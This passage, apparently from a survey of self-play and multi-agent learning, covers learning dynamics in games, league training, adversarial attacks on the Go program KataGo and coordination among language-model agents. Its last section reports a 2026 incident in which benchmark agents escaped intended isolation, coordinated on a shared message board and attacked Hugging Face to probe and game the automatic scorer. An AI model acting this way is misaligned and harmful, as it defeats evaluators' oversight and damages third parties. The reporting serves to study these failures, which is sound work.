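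Engineers can get similar realism without demonstrations if they write more of the rules themselves. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, July 2026) describes a self-play system that penalizes drivers for running red lights and stop signs. It also adds cars controlled by fixed rules, so the policy cannot rely on meeting only copies of itself. Its realism score for vehicles was 0.740, almost the same as SPACeR's, and only 0.6 per cent of simulated vehicles collided. For pedestrians and cyclists, it scored 0.688, compared with SPACeR's 0.729. Training the policy for this test took 32 GPUs.

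A traffic rule is easiest to specify when a simulator can check it from one vehicle's movements, as with stopping at a line. Whether a vehicle gave way also depends on what the other driver would have done. Sisask and colleagues therefore suggest combining self-play with human data for this rule, but they have not yet repeated their 63 junction tests with a policy anchored to human data.

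## What the mathematics of learning in games says about prediction

Forecasts about self-play have often failed because someone overlooked a detail, such as the movement rule that made box surfing possible in hide-and-seek. But even full knowledge of the rules isn't always enough to predict where learning will lead. Mathematicians study this problem in games small enough to write as a payoff table, with learning rules simple enough to write as equations. The outcome is easy to predict in some of these games, but in others nobody can predict it.

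### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player, Row, wins a point from the second, Column, if the coins match, and loses a point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time.

Suppose Row shows heads with probability x and Column with probability y. The standard model of how they learn, replicator dynamics, comes from evolutionary biology. The probability of each action grows or shrinks in proportion to how much better or worse the action does than the player's current average. For matching pennies this gives

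dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

Row moves towards heads whenever Column favours heads, and Column moves away from heads whenever Row does. If both start out favouring heads, Column switches to tails, Row follows, Column switches back, Row follows again, and the cycle repeats. PPO works on a similar principle, but replicator dynamics, unlike PPO, assume that players know their exact expected payoffs and adjust continuously.

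These equations keep the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) constant, so play moves around a closed loop. If Row starts at 0.9 and Column at 0.5, Row's probability of heads swings between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

The averages of x and y over a loop nevertheless equal their equilibrium values. Dividing the first equation by x(1 − x) turns its left side into the rate of change of ln(x/(1 − x)), which has the same value at the start and end of a loop. The right side, 2(2y − 1), must therefore average zero, so y averages 0.5. The same argument applies to x.

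A forecaster who knows only the equilibrium can therefore predict how often Row will show heads in the long run, but not what Row will do next. The long-run frequency also doesn't show how exploitable Row is at any given moment. For example, when Row shows heads 90 per cent of the time, an opponent who always shows tails wins 0.8 points per round on average.

Larger zero-sum games can behave similarly. In *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, Boone and Piliouras (2019) studied replicator dynamics in zero-sum evolutionary games. They proved that if some equilibrium uses every action, then from almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. Otherwise, actions that appear in no equilibrium die out, so a forecaster can at least predict which actions will disappear. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) extends the results on recurrence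 and averages to certain networks of many players.

### Chaos in random games

Learning can be far less regular when players have many actions. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated pairs of players with 50 moves each and randomly drawn payoffs. Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it by

Qᵢ ← (1 − α)Qᵢ + uᵢ

where uᵢ is the move's expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy and α is the rate at which the player forgets. The player then chooses move i with a probability proportional to e^(βQᵢ), so a higher β favours high-scoring moves more strongly. Without forgetting, this rule corresponds to replicator dynamics. Galla and Farmer also varied the correlation between the two players' payoffs, from −1 for a zero-sum game to 0 for unrelated payoffs.

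Strategies settled when the game was nearly zero-sum and the players forgot quickly. When the players' payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long, learning was usually chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between starting points grew exponentially. In one example, the probability of a move was occasionally very high but at other times as low as 10⁻⁷². Galla and Farmer argue that no observer could collect enough past play to forecast such complicated motion by looking for similar situations in it.

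Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to p players. For unrelated payoffs, suitably scaled, they calculated that learning settles on a single point only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three, 3.30 for five and 4.95 for ten. With a ratio of 3, four players would settle but five would not. However fast the players forget relative to β, a large enough group will not settle on a single point, and Sanders and colleagues found that this also holds when payoffs conflict.

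Sanders and colleagues could not solve each random game separately, so they derived one equation for a typical action, averaged over all such games. The other players' influence appears in this equation as random noise, whose strength must match the fluctuations that the equation produces. They then assumed that the strategies had settled, added a small disturbance and calculated whether it would die away. Each additional player strengthens the feedback, so players must forget faster for the disturbance to die away.

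The calculation assumes that every player has infinitely many actions, and it finds only the point where play stops settling. The evidence for chaos beyond that point comes from simulations, and in the five-player simulations each player had only four actions. These small games settled at somewhat lower ratios than the theory predicts.

Players can also settle without learning to play well. Forgetting pulls them towards random choice, and Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) point out in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* that play may therefore settle far from any equilibrium.

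A bigger reservation is that the payoffs are random, so the payoff for one combination of actions gives no information about the payoff for any other. In driving or Dota 2, similar actions usually have similar results, and designers choose rewards that reward skill. Even a modest change in the assumptions matters, as Chan and Galla (2026) found in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*. In their model, many players, each with two actions, play against everyone else at once. They found that some of the behaviour reported for an earlier version occurs only in the special case it assumed, where neither action has a built-in advantage. They nevertheless confirmed that games with many players are often unlearnable.

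These results can also help forecasters. Galla and Farmer compare their parameters to the Reynolds number, which engineers use to judge in advance whether a flow is likely to be turbulent. For games with two players and two actions, Pangallo and colleagues could predict the likely behaviour from the payoff table when players respond strongly to payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, learning settles on one outcome. Games like the narrow road have several stable outcomes, while games like matching pennies can produce cycles or mild chaos. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) adds an efficient test of whether a given cycle is stable under replicator dynamics.

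### Games that imitate other systems

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that, for essentially any process that smooth equations describe, there is a two-player game in which learning by replicator dynamics follows that process as closely and for as long as desired. Both players have the same payoff table and start from the same strategy, so this is self-play in its simplest form.

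The proof converts the process into a game. Andrade and colleagues first approximate its equations with polynomials and rewrite these as a model of competing species. They then add more species to reduce all the interactions to simple ones between pairs. Finally, they turn the populations into probabilities of actions and the strengths of the interactions into payoffs. Edward Lorenz's three-equation system, famous for the "butterfly effect", becomes a game with 11 actions, and this conversion is exact.

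In the Lorenz game, the players' average regret tends to zero, so neither would have had a higher long-run average payoff with any single fixed strategy. Researchers commonly judge learning algorithms by regret, but an algorithm can evidently do well by this measure while its strategy moves chaotically.

A year later, in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) used the same conversion to make a game imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can carry out any computation. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever halt, which is known as the halting problem. Other mathematicians had already built a system of polynomial equations in which a moving point enters a certain region exactly when a given computation halts. Andrade and colleagues turned that system into a game. A procedure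 that could always determine whether learning will ever reach a given set of strategies would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists and the question is undecidable.

The theorem concerns sets of strategies that represent the end of a computation. Andrade and colleagues infer that nobody can determine in general whether learning converges to an equilibrium, because this is a special case of the same question. But a special case of an undecidable question can be decidable, so the claim that convergence to equilibrium is undecidable would need its own proof.

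The construction is also far from practice. It guarantees a suitable game with at most about 10¹⁷ actions, although much smaller ones may exist. It relies on continuous time, but real algorithms learn in steps. For multiplicative weights, the step-by-step counterpart of replicator dynamics, Andrade and colleagues could simulate only computations with a known time limit, because their bound on the accumulated error grows exponentially.

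Real training runs also have a time limit. Whether a run will reach a certain strategy within a million updates is always decidable, because an engineer can run the updates and check. That forecast takes as much computation as the training, but the theorem doesn't rule out one that takes less for a particular game.

### Equilibrium as a forecast

A forecaster might ignore the path of learning and simply predict that it will end at a Nash equilibrium. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, proved that this can fail under any learning rule of a broad kind. Their example is a game with three actions for each player, shown here with Row's payoff first:

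| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine outcomes are equilibria. They form a loop that runs from AA to AC, BC, BB, CB, CA and back to AA. Each step changes one player's action without lowering that player's payoff, and every mixture of the old and new actions is also an equilibrium.

Milionis and colleagues ask whether a learning rule could make play that starts near this whole loop stay near it and all other play eventually approach it. If a continuous rule did this, the set of all possible strategies would need to have a hole, as the loop does. It has none, because it can be shrunk smoothly to a point. So if a continuous rule keeps nearby play near the loop, there must be some starting points from which play doesn't approach it.

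The theorem covers learning rules that are deterministic and depend only on the players' current strategies. PPO learns from random samples, and OpenAI Five also trained against stored opponents, so the theorem covers neither. The example also depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost no randomly drawn game has. For approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy, the result holds for a range of games, but only those with payoffs close to this one's.

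*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) stresses how narrow the original theorem is. In any game, a rule could pick one equilibrium and move play straight toward it from any starting point. Play would always reach it, although the rest of a loop like the one above would not be stable. But the players would have to know the equilibrium in advance, and finding one is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. Computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve these problems efficiently in all cases.

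Biggar and colleagues proved that computing even one step of this rule would be as hard as finding an equilibrium. The step points along a line that contains an equilibrium, and they found an efficient way to locate any equilibrium on a given line. Anyone who could compute the step efficiently could therefore find the equilibrium efficiently.

They conjecture that the same is true of every rule that reaches an equilibrium in all games. Assuming that certain classes of problem differ in difficulty, they proved versions of this for two families of rules and for rules with an easily computed measure of progress. They did not prove the general conjecture, and they showed that the usual method of proof is unlikely to work. If the conjecture is right, players may be unable to learn an equilibrium in some games because the necessary calculations are too hard, not because no suitable rule exists.

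### Games with a shared payoff

Cooperative games are easier to forecast. In a potential game, one function changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. In a common-reward game, the shared reward is such a function. Suppose the two drivers on the narrow road learn separately and keep left with probabilities x and y. Under replicator dynamics, their expected reward R = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) changes at the rate

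dR/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)² + y(1 − y)(2x − 1)²

Neither term can be negative, so the reward never falls. Learning cannot cycle as it does in matching pennies, because the reward would have to fall after rising.

As with a shared policy, the starting point determines which convention the drivers reach. If x + y is greater than 1, both end up keeping left, and if it is less than 1, both end up keeping right. A driver who starts at 0.9 will end up on the left with a partner who starts at 0.2, but on the right with one who starts at 0.05. Small differences in the starting point change the outcome only when x + y is close to 1. The lever game has nine such peaks of equal height, so a forecaster can be sure that learning will climb without knowing where it will end.

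Learning may also settle on an outcome that is not the best one available. If keeping right together were worth 2 points and keeping left together only 1, two drivers who each began by keeping left 70 per cent of the time would still settle on the left.

Sanders and colleagues also found many resting points in random games when the players had positively correlated payoffs and long memories. With fast forgetting, only one remained. In the equations, forgetting has the same effect as the entropy bonus that Forkel and colleagues used to make separate training runs agree. On the narrow road, a single resting point remains once α/β exceeds 0.5. That makes the outcome easy to predict but not useful, because the drivers then choose sides at random and score only 0.5.

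The reward is certain to rise only if the steps are small. Congestion games, in which players choose between routes that get slower as more people use them, are also potential games. Suppose a share x of drivers takes the first of two identical roads, and each update multiplies the odds of choosing that road by e^(−a(2x − 1)), where a is the step size. When a is below 4, traffic settles with half the drivers on each road. When a is 4.62, drivers overreact, and the first road's share ends up alternating between 80 and 20 per cent. This rule is a form of multiplicative weights, which can also produce chaos in congestion games, even with only two routes.

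### Unsettled, sensitive and undecidable

The claim that learning never settles is easy to confuse with the claims that it is sensitive to small differences and that no general forecasting procedure exists. Failure to settle rules out only the forecast that strategies will stop changing. The alternating traffic never settles, but anyone who has seen two updates can predict the next thousand. In matching pennies, a forecaster who knows the starting point can calculate the whole loop.

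Sensitivity to small errors limits how far ahead learning can be forecast. If an error in measuring the players' strategies doubles every 1,000 updates, a measurement a million times more precise extends the forecast by only about 20,000 updates. Long-run statistics may still be predictable, just as a climate can be predictable when the weather a month ahead is not. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for congestion games with two options. It describes chaotic learning by a probability distribution that stays the same from one update to the next. Where such a distribution captures the typical behaviour, a forecaster can use it to calculate average payoffs, costs and regret without knowing the strategy at any particular time.

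Knowing the average strategy isn't always enough to predict the average cost. In the traffic example, the first road's average share is 50 per cent, the same as at equilibrium. But if travel time on each road is proportional to its share of the traffic, the average driver's time is proportional to x² + (1 − x)², where x is the first road's share. This is 0.5 at equilibrium and 0.68 when the shares are 80 and 20 per cent, so the swings make journeys 36 per cent longer. Bielawski and colleagues proved a general version. If strategies average out to the equilibrium, the average of any cost with a bowl-shaped curve like this one is at least as high as its equilibrium value.

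Undecidability is the strongest of the three claims, because it holds even when the starting point and the rules are known exactly. Predicting a game's long-run averages instead doesn't avoid the problem in general, since those averages may also depend on whether a computation halts. But undecidability only rules out a procedure that works for every game, and a particular game can still be easy to forecast. Biggar and colleagues suggest predicting the region of strategies where replicator dynamics end up, instead of an equilibrium. They conjecture that an efficient algorithm can find these regions in any game. This need not contradict the undecidability theorem, because one can know the region without knowing whether play will visit every part of it.

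Even when difficult behaviour provably exists in a game, learners may not usually encounter it. *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (2021) describes a variant of matching pennies in which some starting points lead to endless cycles, but in simulations almost all led to one of two stable equilibria with the highest possible total payoff. The repeatable stages in hide-and-seek likewise suggest that learning in a designed game can be much more regular than the worst case.

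None of these theorems directly describes a large neural network trained on samples of play. A change that improves such a network's play in one situation also alters its play in others, so training does not adjust each action's probability separately. This might reduce the chaos or add to it, and the theorems don't show which.

Statistical forecasts for such systems must therefore come from actual training runs, and one run may not be enough. Bielawski and colleagues found that a single congestion game can have several long-run patterns, with chaos from some starting points and a regular cycle from others. A forecaster could not use averages from one run, however long, to predict a run that began elsewhere, and would need to sample many starting points.

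## Why strong self-play agents still lose to unfamiliar opponents

A self-play agent practises only in situations that it and its copies create. If none of them tries a strategy, the agent never learns to counter it, however many games it plays. Weaknesses that are easy to find tend to disappear, because some version of the agent stumbles on them and later versions adapt. The weaknesses that remain are hard to discover through self-play, but they may be easy to exploit once someone knows about them.

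In two-player zero-sum games, an idealized form of self-play avoids this problem. If each new policy is a perfect reply to the average of all earlier ones, that average approaches a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can beat in the long run. In practice, training finds approximate replies, often only to recent policies.

### Ratings and exploitability

Exploitability is the amount that the best possible opponent could win from a policy. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for a whole set of strategies, which with two players gives

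e = ½ [ (b₁ − u₁) + (b₂ − u₂) ]

where uᵢ is player i's average payoff and bᵢ the most that player i could get by changing only its own strategy. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. If two players both always choose rock, each earns 0 but could earn 1 by switching to paper, so e is 1.

Suppose four people play rock-paper-scissors in a league. Three of them always make the same move, and the fourth chooses at random. The table shows their average payoffs per round.

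| Player | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Against random | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four break even overall, so they have the same Elo rating, and Elo predicts an even score in every match. But each of the first three loses every round to one of the others.

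A computer can calculate exploitability exactly in small games, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for an exact calculation. In large games, researchers freeze a policy and train a new opponent to beat it. The opponent's winnings are a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, because a better opponent might win more. If the opponent wins nothing, the policy may be sound, or the opponent may have needed more training.

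*GARIP* (2026) used this test on several small games. In Connect Four and Othello, policies were harder to exploit when training kept them close to a running average of their earlier versions. In a piece-dropping game on a 3×4 board, plain self-play did not cycle, and the same constraint only weakened the policy. The benefit of the constraint therefore depends on how often strategies in a game beat one another in a circle.

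### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed a general answer for games that people play for enjoyment. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies of similar skill that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle because there are few ways to play almost perfectly or to lose to everybody, but a vast number of ways to be mediocre.

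In the simplest version, the strategies form layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. For example, a game might have rock, paper and scissors in one layer and a single expert strategy above them. An agent that only has to beat its latest version can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back forever. If it has to beat both rock and paper, it must find the expert strategy, because scissors loses to rock. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that progress is certain in a layered game if every new strategy beats the whole training population and the population is at least as large as the widest layer still to be crossed. But they know of no simple way to find that width without searching the entire game.

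The layers can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Each strategy in their construction encodes its own number in the order of its first stones. It then reads its opponent's number and either plays to win or resigns, according to a fixed table chosen to produce the cycle. Nobody would play this way, so the proof shows how many cycles are possible but doesn't show how many a learning agent will meet.

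To study more sensible play, the researchers sampled about 1,000 strategies per game, mostly from search programs of different strengths. In all the real games they tested, cycles were most common at middling skill. In simulations of learning, small populations kept cycling through strategies, while populations above a critical size nearly always reached the best strategy in the sample. Some games invented for research behaved differently. In Blotto, where players divide forces among several battlefields, stronger play required mixing more and more strategies.

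*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) examined games between people and found many cycles among players rated 1300 to 1700, well below master level. These results suggest that few opponents should beat a very strong agent only because of their style. However, the samples contained few strategies designed to exploit a particular opponent, and the Go analysis used a 3×3 board.

### AlphaStar's league

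DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, trained against agents built to find strategies that could beat it. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a league with three kinds of agent, all of which began by imitating human games.

Main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played themselves in about 35 per cent of games and otherwise mostly played frozen copies of agents from earlier in training. The two kinds of exploiter did not have to be good in general. Main exploiters trained chiefly against the current main agents. Once a main exploiter beat all the current main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation stage. League exploiters looked for strategies that beat every player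 in the league.

An exploiter is useful only if the main agents meet it often enough to learn a defence. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, the league gives that opponent a weight of

(1 − x)^p

where a larger p concentrates games on the hardest opponents. Suppose an agent beats 899 opponents 90 per cent of the time and always loses to one other. If it chose opponents at random, it would meet that one in 0.1 per cent of games. With p at 2, it meets it in 10 per cent.

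The full league trained 12 agents for 44 days and saved almost 900 players. To test its parts, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller leagues on one map:

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column measures how well one league does against another when each side uses its best mixture of players. A higher figure means the league is harder to exploit. The exploiters thus improved both ratings and robustness.

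Another test compared ways of choosing opponents. Plain self-play and a mixture of self-play and weighted past opponents reached almost the same Elo rating, 1,519 and 1,540 respectively. But the self-play agent's win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the mixture, so its Elo rating hardly reflected how much it had forgotten.

AlphaStar finished above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study its play and then face it again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't directly measure how well it would resist repeated attempts to exploit it.

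League training has also helped in a fighting game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that newly trained opponents beat agents trained with independent PPO more than 90 per cent of the time. Agents trained in a league, or by a related method that adds replies to mixtures of earlier policies, were generally more robust than one trained by ordinary single-player PPO. People could still beat the tested agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment.

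### The attack on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat one frozen version of it. These attackers had no access to KataGo's parameters, but they could run its network on any position, and they used it to predict KataGo's replies when searching ahead. Each attacker trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

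The first attacker was trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while a few enemy stones still stood in KataGo's territory. Under the scoring rules, KataGo then scored no points for that territory. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a rule against such passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played.

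They then trained another attacker against the patched program, using 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. This one exploited a real misjudgement of the board. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounded the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring, often until just one move before.

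The attacker won 97.3 per cent of games against unpatched KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. At ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

The attacker beat KataGo but otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. Since KataGo beats those amateurs, all three would have to belong to the same layer of the spinning top. Czarnecki and colleagues also have a looser version, which ranks clusters of strategies by how well each cluster does as a whole. But if these three were the only strategies, the equilibrium would use each about a third of the time, and they would form one cluster. The spinning top may describe typical play well, but a strong agent near the top can still lose to a specialist.

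One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without computer help. The expert won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other people repeated the trick against several independently trained programs. Players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

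### Attempts at defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08 per cent, from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that examined only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games against the same network, even when the network examined 4,096 positions per move.

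*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table includes one result from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same study by the research institute FAR.AI.

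| Defence | Positions examined per move | Wins by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers received different amounts of training. All the attacks in the table used rings, but the shapes differed. A person who understands one shape can easily handle the others, but the networks did not generalize this way.

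The engineers had prepared the December 2023 network for rings, but another attacker found a different weakness. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly and used the recapture rules to revive a dead group. The attacker was trained with 6 per cent as much compute as KataGo and won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a new attacker with less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

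Because the transformer also failed, convolution is an unlikely cause. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines the two designs. Tseng and colleagues report that this network is more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable. They suspect that self-play itself is the cause, since a program has little reason to explore unusual positions when its opponent has the same habits. They left comparisons with other training methods, including leagues, to future work.

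### Go programs in 2026

The published attacks do not cover KataGo's newest networks. The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and the KataGo project released a large new one in April 2026. The new network may be harder to beat, but several earlier networks also resisted the old attackers until researchers trained new attackers.

三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can still exploit this weakness. Ke said a person can beat top programs by playing confusing, apparently foolish moves, even after giving the program nine stones. He also claimed that the method would have beaten AlphaGo, but nobody tested it on AlphaGo at the time.

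KataGo is much harder to beat with ordinary strong play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin started with a two-stone advantage and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. In the deciding game, Shin avoided complicated fights and built up secure territory. He thus needed a two-stone advantage to win by normal means, whereas Wang and colleagues' expert had beaten an older KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone advantage.

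### Whether rare weaknesses matter

These rings of stones rarely arise in ordinary games, which explains why KataGo remained useful to players and analysts for years. A program's average results are a good guide to how it will perform against opponents who don't choose their moves to target its weaknesses.

A weakness that is rare in ordinary play still matters when opponents can choose the situation. Suppose a fatal position arises in one of every 100,000 ordinary games. A test of 10,000 games would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, but an opponent who knows how to create the position could use it in nearly every game. OpenAI Five's 42 public losses followed this pattern on a small scale, since one team was responsible for ten of them.

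Keeping a system private gives only limited protection, because an attacker may be able to practise on a public system and then use the same method against the private one. Wang and colleagues' attacker trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People who adapted its method did much better against these programs.

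An agent can also face unfamiliar play when nobody is trying to exploit it. Its opponents may be beginners, players from another region or people who have learned a new style from other programs. Unfamiliar teammates cause similar failures, even though they are trying to help the agent. Past results are a good guide to future performance only if the agent's future partners and opponents resemble those in the test.

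The harm a failure causes and the time available to repair it matter too. Tseng and colleagues found that learning to resist a known attack took relatively little compute; over their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defences. Developers of a Go program can therefore accept some losses while they retrain it, though opponents may then find another weakness. An operator whose system could cause serious harm the first time it fails cannot rely on repairing it afterwards.

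## Unplanned coordination among language-model agents

A self-play agent usually works well with copies of itself but often fails with partners it did not train with. Language-model agents, which use a language model and software tools to carry out tasks, often work in groups whose members all run the same model, but these copies may never have trained together.

How far the lessons of self-play apply to language-model agents depends on how the agents were trained. Most of the experiments described here used released models without further training, so the agents could adapt to one another only through what they read. The s3 teams, by contrast, trained together under a team reward.

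An internal OpenAI research model was behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says it trained this model for persistence and for collaboration among agents, among other abilities. OpenAI's frontier models learn to use a tool that lets an agent start a few others, delegate work to them and exchange information. Such training gives a model practice in working with other agents, but OpenAI does not describe it as self-play. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards.

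### Copies that cannot communicate

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested how well copies of a model coordinate when they can't exchange messages. They gave 13 released models a series of games, each played once, and told every model that the other players were copies of it. They call this self-play, but the copies played each other only during the test and did not learn from the games.

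The benchmark compares the players' joint payoff a with a Nash equilibrium:

s = (a − N) / (O − N) if a is at least N

s = (a − N) / (N − W) if a is less than N

Here O and W are the best and worst possible joint payoffs, and N is the joint payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium. A score of 0 matches that equilibrium, 1 is the best possible result, and −1 is the worst.

Players can get a positive score just by reaching a better equilibrium than the worst one. On the narrow road, the worst equilibrium is for both drivers to choose sides at random, which earns them 1 point between them. Both keeping left is also an equilibrium, but it earns them 2 points and scores 1 on the benchmark. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, so a positive score there does mean that the players did better than equilibrium. Most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in that game. They may have reasoned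 that a copy would make the same choice, but the benchmark never tested them against a player that wasn't a copy, so a general tendency to cooperate could also explain the scores.

Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four. The 11 smaller models were open-weight and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. Most of them made partial gains, but size did not predict success. Mistral 7B, for example, did better in two-player games than the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

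Several of the smaller models did very badly when the players had to choose different actions. If two copies see the same information and each picks the first of two actions with probability p, they differ with probability

2p(1 − p)

which is never more than a half. They can match every time, however, by setting p to 0 or 1. To differ reliably, copies need something that distinguishes them. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games too, so it probably used some such difference, perhaps which copy was Player 1.

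Results were much worse in games between two teams of two or three agents. With two actions, eight of the 11 smaller models scored below the Nash baseline in three of the six kinds of game. With three actions, nearly every model scored below it in nearly every kind of game. Gemma 4 e4B was one of the two best models in teams but middling in pairs, so testing pairs would not have identified it as one of the best in teams.

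The team results don't cover the strongest models, because Sinishaw and colleagues left out Gemini and GPT-5.6 to save money. The included models also had only one attempt and couldn't test their choices, unlike the coding agents that wrote compatible programs for Overcooked.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. It had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave messages in a shared software service. OpenAI invited METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. A research model ran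 about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 5 per cent.

Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve in the permitted way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22 per cent). Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

The agents were looking for a general way to get the automatic scorer to pass them. METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and counted every motive it found in each. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

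The agents made much of this effort because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers the benchmark asked for. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers. A forecaster who knew the real scoring rules would probably have expected them to do that, and would not have foreseen the larger project or the attack.

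The agents divided the work among themselves. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and others took on parts of its projects. The agents developed rules for who controlled a shared resource and how to pause or veto an action, although these rules sometimes failed. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own results so that others could learn from them. Several of these volunteers already expected to fail their own tasks, so they had little to lose. In OpenAI Five, engineers had encouraged such sacrifices by sharing rewards among the heroes. METR did not investigate whether training explained the agents' sacrifices.

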